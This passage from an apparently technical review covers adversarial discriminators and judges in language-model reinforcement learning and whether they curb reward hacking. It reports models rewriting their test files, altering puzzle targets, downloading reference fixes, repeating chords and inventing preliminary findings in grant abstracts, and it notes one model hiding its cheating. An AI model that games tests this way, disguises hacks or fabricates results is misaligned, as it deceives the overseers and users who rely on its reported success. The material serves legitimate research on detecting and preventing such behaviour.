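RAL's remedy is an update gate, which skips the judge's update when the running average of its accuracy is above a threshold (90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks). The system forces an update after 20 or 50 skips in a row to keep the judge from falling too far behind.

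GAD instead warms up the student and discriminator before adversarial training so that they start more evenly matched. For one pass through the data, the student learns to imitate the teacher while the discriminator trains alongside it. Removing the student's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, and removing the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

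Zhu and Wang weakened their discriminator and found that holding down its accuracy does not guarantee a useful reward. A student can also learn from a highly accurate discriminator. In one later GAD run, the student improved even though the discriminator was right about 89% of the time on average.

### Exploits that the discriminator forgets

If a discriminator trains only on the policy's latest outputs, it can forget how to recognise earlier ones, and the policy can then return to them. Cai and colleagues saw this when they trained RARO without a memory of past answers. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing severely as the policy cycled through patterns that temporarily fooled it. Eventually the critic output a tie every time. Accuracy was 35.4%, the lowest of their variants.

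Their remedy is a replay buffer of past answers, which supplies half of the critic's training examples. The other half come from the current policy. In its most demanding experiment, RAL draws a third of the judge's examples from a buffer of the last 500 batches. It also smooths the reward by scoring answers with a slowly moving average of the judge's recent versions.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory on GAD. They kept a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's response and an old student response, and drew half of every discriminator batch from this pool. The batch size stayed the same, so the discriminator used no extra computing power. The student still learned only from its fresh responses.

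They illustrate the benefit with a student that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on fresh responses then trains on refusals and gets little training in recognising invented facts, though the student could easily produce them again. With the pool, half the discriminator's loss still comes from older responses, so it must keep scoring the inventions below the teacher's answers to reach a low loss.

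The pool also makes the reward less sensitive to the latest batch. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal discriminator then scores A above B by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

If the pool contains A and B equally often, the mixture of fresh and old responses contains A 35% of the time, and the gap shrinks to

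log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = 2.01

If there were only two kinds of answer, GRPO's rescaling would cancel this change. With more kinds, the pool shrinks some reward gaps more than others and so changes which answers training favours most. The drawback is that the reward now partly reflects earlier versions of the student. The mathematical argument for the pool assumes that this bias is smaller than the noise the pool removes.

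Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student, and had three language models judge them on four sets of prompts. The pool improved on ordinary GAD in all 24 comparisons, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the student and the judge. The comparisons share prompts and students, so the 24 results are not independent. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.087 to 0.068.

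The pool held only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, so it mainly smoothed the reward rather than serving as a long memory. In the same experiments, one judge's scores showed almost no advantage for GAD itself over ordinary fine-tuning. The Qwen student averaged 42.6 with GAD, 42.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 43.9 with the pool.

### Telling style from substance

If the references are neater than the policy's answers, a discriminator can tell them apart by neatness alone, as it could by the red chair in the robot's demonstrations. Supporters of these methods hope that once the policy's answers are equally neat, the discriminator will have to find another difference, and that eventually only differences in quality will be left. RAL's results on multiplication fit this account. By the end, the judge's accuracy had fallen almost to chance, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers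 closer to the right one.

Developers can also remove cues by hand. RAL shows the judge only the final answer, and for abstracts it strips out line breaks and repeated spaces. For Countdown-Code, it shows only the arithmetic expression and whether the test file has changed. The judge could still tell generated solutions from references at the end of training. This may be because many puzzles have several correct solutions and the generator tended to produce different ones from GPT-5.5, in which case the judge was marking down correct answers for being unusual.

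Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the labels instead. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from experts' written reasoning and can score each token, so it can locate errors in an argument. It labels the policy's reasoning positive if it reaches the expert's final answer. It also adds errors to the expert's reasoning, for instance by changing a number, and labels the result negative. Both groups contain text in the expert's style and the policy's, so style is a poor guide to the label.

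On school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 56% accuracy when the labels took final answers into account and 31% when they did not. Using both these labels and the corrupted examples, rather than neither, raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.54 and lowered the correlation between reward and correct formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

However, comparing final answers with an expert's is very close to using an answer key. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine settings when Fanconi and colleagues chose the best version of the reward for each, but an actual verifier did better in all nine. Rewarding every token could lower accuracy. One model reached 85.8% on the school problems with a single score at the end of its reasoning and 38.4% with a score for every token. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy did not.

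### Convincing grant proposals

The hardest test of RAL was to write the abstract of a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only its title. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. The evaluators were five leading language models and people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in a biomedical field. They saw a real abstract and a generated one with the same title and had to pick the generated one. Evaluators who could not tell the two apart would be wrong half the time.

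| Writer of the abstract | Human experts wrong | Language models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| The generator before RAL | 44% | 4% or less |
| The generator after RAL | 55% | 35% |

The experts could not distinguish the trained generator's abstracts from real ones, but they had already been wrong 44% of the time before the generator was trained. The final figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The change in the language models' judgments is much clearer. They still did better than chance, so the abstracts differed from real ones in ways the experts missed. The commercial models were only prompted, so the table does not show how well they would do after similar training.

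One generated abstract proposes a nanomedicine for acute kidney injury and reports that it worked better in preliminary mouse studies than the most advanced rival drug in development. The generator had only the title, so these results are made up. The real application with that title describes different particles, made from tellurium and caffeic acid, and different preliminary results. The generated version fooled all five language models and most of the experts.

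Bou and colleagues observed that later in training, the generated abstracts contained hypotheses based on purported preliminary findings, with experiments designed to test them. They regard this as a sign of more coherent scientific argument, and it may well be, but the findings were made up. The reward encouraged such invention because real applicants often have preliminary findings to report, so an abstract without any is easier to recognise as generated.

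Resemblance to the references guarantees correctness only for some tasks. Each multiplication problem has one right answer, and the references contain it, so a generator whose answers always match the references is always right. A grant title could fit many abstracts, and neither the title nor the abstract is enough to determine whether an experiment took place. Even a perfect discriminator could therefore check only whether an abstract reads like a real one. It would also penalise an abstract that was better than the real ones if the improvement made it distinguishable from them.

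Bou and colleagues propose giving the same real research results to both the generator and the judge. The judge could then learn to catch abstracts that contradict these results, because real abstracts would rarely do so. It still could not check claims that the results do not cover.

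## Does adding a discriminator to another reward prevent reward hacking?

A test suite checks whether a patch passes, but not how, so a model can earn reward by exploiting the tests. Several groups have combined the tests with a discriminator that learns what human patches look like, hoping that exploits will look different and so lose their reward. The tests are still needed because the discriminator doesn't reliably measure whether a patch works.

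### A verifier multiplied by a discriminator

The multiplied reward for bug fixing mentioned at the start comes from a method that Damani and colleagues call verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL). For a response y to a prompt x, the reward is

(1 if y passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × D(φ(y), x)

Here φ(y) is whatever the designers let the discriminator see of the response, such as the finished code without the reasoning. D is the estimated probability that it came from the demonstrations. Each training step runs as follows:

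1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. The verifier checks them, and those that fail earn 0.
3. The discriminator scores those that pass, and this score is their reward.
4. GRPO updates the policy, without dividing by the standard deviation.
5. The discriminator trains on demonstrations and on passing responses. Half of these responses are recent and half come from the whole run so far.

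Failed responses get zero reward whatever score the discriminator gives them, so it doesn't need to recognise them. It can specialise in telling demonstrations from responses that pass, which include any hacks. As in RAL, the system skips updating the discriminator when its accuracy is too high, here 80% or more on the latest responses.

Earlier work had also used a discriminator alongside another reward. *Correlated Proxies* used one to estimate how far a policy had drifted from a base policy, and subtracted a penalty for the drift. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) rewards a model both for correct answers and for the scores a discriminator gives each slice of its reasoning. The discriminator is itself rewarded partly for scores that agree with the correctness of the final answer, whereas VARL's discriminator learns only to recognise demonstrations.

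### Why multiply instead of add?

Suppose the discriminator gives 0.02 to a response that rewrites the test file, and 0.5 to any honest attempt.

| Response | Verifier | Discriminator | Multiplied reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hack | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they earn 0.1 on average when the rewards are multiplied, compared with 0.02 for hacking every time. When the rewards are added, honest attempts earn 0.7 on average and hacking every time earns 1.02. Training on the product therefore favours honest attempts, while training on the sum favours hacking until honest attempts succeed more than 52% of the time.

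In this example, a discriminator weight above about 1.7 would also correct the sum. But somebody would have to find the right weight for each task, and a heavy weight also gives a high reward to convincing wrong answers.

The product's protection against reward hacking also depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a hack were the only response in its group to earn any reward, the division would cancel the reduction in the hack's reward, just as it would cancel the penalties for detected hacks described earlier.

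How the discriminator's output is converted into a reward also matters. With the log-odds reward common in imitation learning, a passing response with a D of 0.1 would receive −2.2, which is less than the 0 for failing. The policy could then raise its reward by getting answers wrong. Damani and colleagues use the probability itself, which lies between 0 and 1.

### Countdown-Code with a discriminator

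The most direct experiment used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can rewrite its own test. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 solutions from o4-mini, 10% of which were hacks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using the flawed test result as a reward, either alone or with the discriminator. The discriminator received the returned files but not the reasoning.

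Without the discriminator, the model stopped attempting the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Its hacking rate stayed above 96% at all three KL weights tested (0, 0.001 and 0.01). With the discriminator, the rate fell to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as in a run trained on the correct reward. Training on the discriminator alone led to little hacking but no meaningful gain in accuracy. Adding the two rewards gave clearly worse results than multiplying them.

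The KL comparison is limited by how small the penalties were. If the fine-tuned model hacks in 1% of its responses, hacking every time adds a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. At a weight of 0.01, this subtracts only 0.05 from a reward that has risen from about 0.2 to 1. A much heavier penalty might have prevented the hacking, though perhaps the model would then have learned less arithmetic. Damani and colleagues also point out that the penalty works token by token, and a hacked response can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one.

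The measure of true accuracy may also miss one kind of cheating. As described, the gold reward runs the model's solution file against the original test. That file contains the puzzle's numbers and target, so the check might not catch a model that changed the target. A Qwen model of the same size cheated this way in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. It probably did not happen here, because training on the gold reward would have rewarded the trick, and accuracy in that run ended only slightly above 60%.

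### When the demonstrations contain hacks

With VARL, the hacking rate rose briefly at around step 30, then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suspect that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to classify them as the model's output.

The formula for the best possible discriminator fits this account. If hacks make up 10% of the demonstrations and 50% of the policy's passing responses, a hack scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest solution scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

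The same formula gives hacks a higher score than honest solutions when hacks are rarer among the policy's passing responses than among the demonstrations. If hacks make up 1% of the passing responses, a hack scores 0.91 and an honest solution 0.48. Hacks also pass every time, while honest attempts often fail. With a perfect discriminator, the policy should therefore settle where hacking and trying honestly earn the same average reward. The table gives that point for a policy whose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, assuming that all problems are equally hard and that the policy's hacks look like those in the demonstrations.

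| Hacks among the demonstrations | Hacks among the policy's responses |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 1.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 64% |

The measured rate of 1% is far below the predicted 14%, so the basic principle alone cannot explain the result. It may have helped that half of the discriminator's examples came from the whole run, so it kept training on the hacks from around step 30 after the policy had mostly stopped using them. The policy's hacks may also have differed from o4-mini's in some way that the discriminator could detect.

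Damani and colleagues did not vary the share of hacks among the demonstrations, so nobody knows how large a share the method tolerates. If most of the demonstrations were hacks, a good discriminator would encourage hacking. They claim only that the discriminator discourages hacking when the demonstrations show desirable behaviour.

### Bug fixes and stories

The other two experiments concern qualities that the main reward ignores. For bug fixing, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with unit tests and a human repair. The prompt included an instruction not to rewrite everything from scratch, but the model still did this when trained on the tests alone. Training with VARL raised its accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the tests alone, and its edits closely matched the human repairs in size.

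Training on the discriminator's reward alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy, presumably because an edit's size is easier to detect than its correctness. Adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them here. A patch looks more human the less it changes, so even the sum consistently rewarded the policy for smaller edits.

For stories, the "verifier" was a language model that compared the policy's story with a human one, so the discriminator supplemented a learned reward. An 8-billion-parameter model trained against this judge alone developed a narrow style. More than half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human ones. With VARL, the stories were more varied and closer to human stories in features such as genre, tone and pacing. A different judge preferred them to human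 stories in 22% of comparisons, up from 2% and slightly below the rate for training without the discriminator.

When the discriminator received the full text of these stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories rose and fell as the two networks adapted to each other. Damani and colleagues therefore had a language model describe each story under five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. The discriminator compared these descriptions instead of the full text, which made training steadier and raised the reward from the judge.

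If the description omits a feature of the stories, the discriminator cannot stop the policy from exploiting that feature. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the descriptions and judged the stories during training, so both rewards could fail to penalize any quirk of writing that the model did not detect.

### A musical accompanist that repeats itself

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) adds a discriminator to the learned reward used to train a model that plays chords under a melody as a person improvises it. The model has to choose each chord using only what it and the person have played so far.

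The main reward measures coherence. Several frozen models, trained on existing songs, score how well the chords fit the melody and whether the two seem to belong to the same song. A policy trained on this reward learned to repeat simple chords that fit almost anything. One musician complained that an earlier system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The reward included a penalty for playing one chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords would avoid it.

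Generative adversarial post-training (GAPT) adds a reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence of chords came from a real song. The discriminator isn't given the melody. In a test where it was, the chords were less varied and fitted the melody less well, perhaps because the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melodies and chords.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, warns that this form of reward can make learning unstable because the reward grows sharply as D approaches 1, reaching 6.9 when D is 0.999. GAPT's update schedule limits the problem. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updates once for every five policy updates. After that, it updates only when the policy's average adversarial reward over three updates exceeds 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. In a run of 1,000 policy updates,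 the discriminator updated 67 times.

The table gives results on melodies held out from training. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating songs, without reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
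| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

GAPT recovered most of the lost diversity. Its advantage in harmony is less certain, because the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The discriminator also raised diversity, from 16.9 to 26.6, when a version of GRPO replaced PPO as the training algorithm.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without being told which was which: the imitation model, the earlier reinforcement learning system and GAPT. They gave GAPT the highest average rating for harmony, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its lead over the earlier system was statistically significant for speed and control but not for harmony. The study doesn't isolate the discriminator's contribution, because the earlier system had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for randomness.

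The discriminator did not prevent every kind of hacking. When Wu and colleagues removed the hand-written penalties, the policy produced sequences that broke the basic format, such as chords held without ever starting. These should be easy to tell from real songs, but GAPT adds its rewards together, so a high coherence score can make up for a low realism score. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed the problem. Doubling the discriminator's weight did not help either, as it lowered harmony to 0.456 and slightly reduced diversity.

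### A critic that must name the error

Unlike VARL and GAPT, *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary that needs no examples of good work. It addresses tasks with too many requirements to check, such as writing a biography with dozens of factual claims or a program that must handle every possible input. A response is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so finding one failure is enough to reject it.

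1. The generator writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The critic, a second language model, reads each response and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a false claim or an input that would break the program.
3. A validator outside both models checks this one point.
4. If the error is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models train on the results, using DPO.

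The critic could report errors that don't exist. For biographies, the validator therefore checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic cites before comparing the claim with Wikipedia. For programs, the validator runs the critic's test on a reference solution to find the correct output.

The share of correct claims in biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter generator rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000. Training against a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%. The gains in programming were smaller. One model's average score across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on ordinary unit tests.

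Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it needed to keep learning. These results are for a 4-billion-parameter generator.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Co-trained critic, random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

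Training against the frozen critic produced a slightly higher share of correct claims, partly because the generator made fewer claims. Against the co-trained critic, the generator made more correct claims and fewer false ones than before training. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The choice of critic had little effect on the final programs. The HumanEval pass rates were 92.1% and 93.3%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

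The method depends on the validator. When the validator's verdicts were random (last row), training did not improve the generator. A critic can direct a reliable validator towards the most likely errors, but it can't replace the validator, and the generator and critic could both exploit a flaw in it.

### Unusual solutions and ordinary-looking hacks

A discriminator that rewards resemblance to demonstrations gives low scores to both hacks and excellent but unfamiliar solutions. One trained on games between human experts, for example, would probably have given AlphaGo's Move 37 a low score. If a hack and an unfamiliar solution both pass the verifier and the discriminator scores each 0.02, VARL gives each a reward of 0.02. Adding the discriminator's score to the verifier's reward of 1 would give each 1.02, which would preserve the reward for the unfamiliar solution but also for the hack.

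In the bug-fixing experiment, however, VARL was about as accurate as training on the tests alone. People had repaired those programs with small edits, so small edits were usually enough. A program that needs a new algorithm would be a harder test of the method.

Designers can make the discriminator less likely to penalize honest but unusual solutions by showing it less. On Countdown-Code, they could show it only whether the test file had changed, and it would then have no basis for penalizing an honest solution, however strange. But designers who know that much about an exploit can usually write a rule against it. In this task, a file comparison reveals every hack. Khalifa and colleagues also point out that filtering hacks out of the demonstrations requires a reliable check only once, before training. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for coding agents, reports that agents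 edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. Its developers responded by withholding the tests until grading and reversing any edits to them.

A discriminator is more useful against exploits that nobody predicted, such as the ominous stories or the repeated chords, but only if the exploit affects what the discriminator sees. *LEGO-RL* also found agents reading a project's version history, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, and in some cases downloading the reference fix. A discriminator that compared only finished patches would score a copied fix highly, because a human wrote it. The developers hid the history while the agents worked.

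More capable policies may also learn to disguise their hacks, since VARL gives a well-disguised hack the same reward as a genuine solution. The largest policy in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the policy that hacked Countdown-Code openly edited its test. Claude Mythos has hidden its cheating, but nobody has yet tested VARL on a model that can do this.
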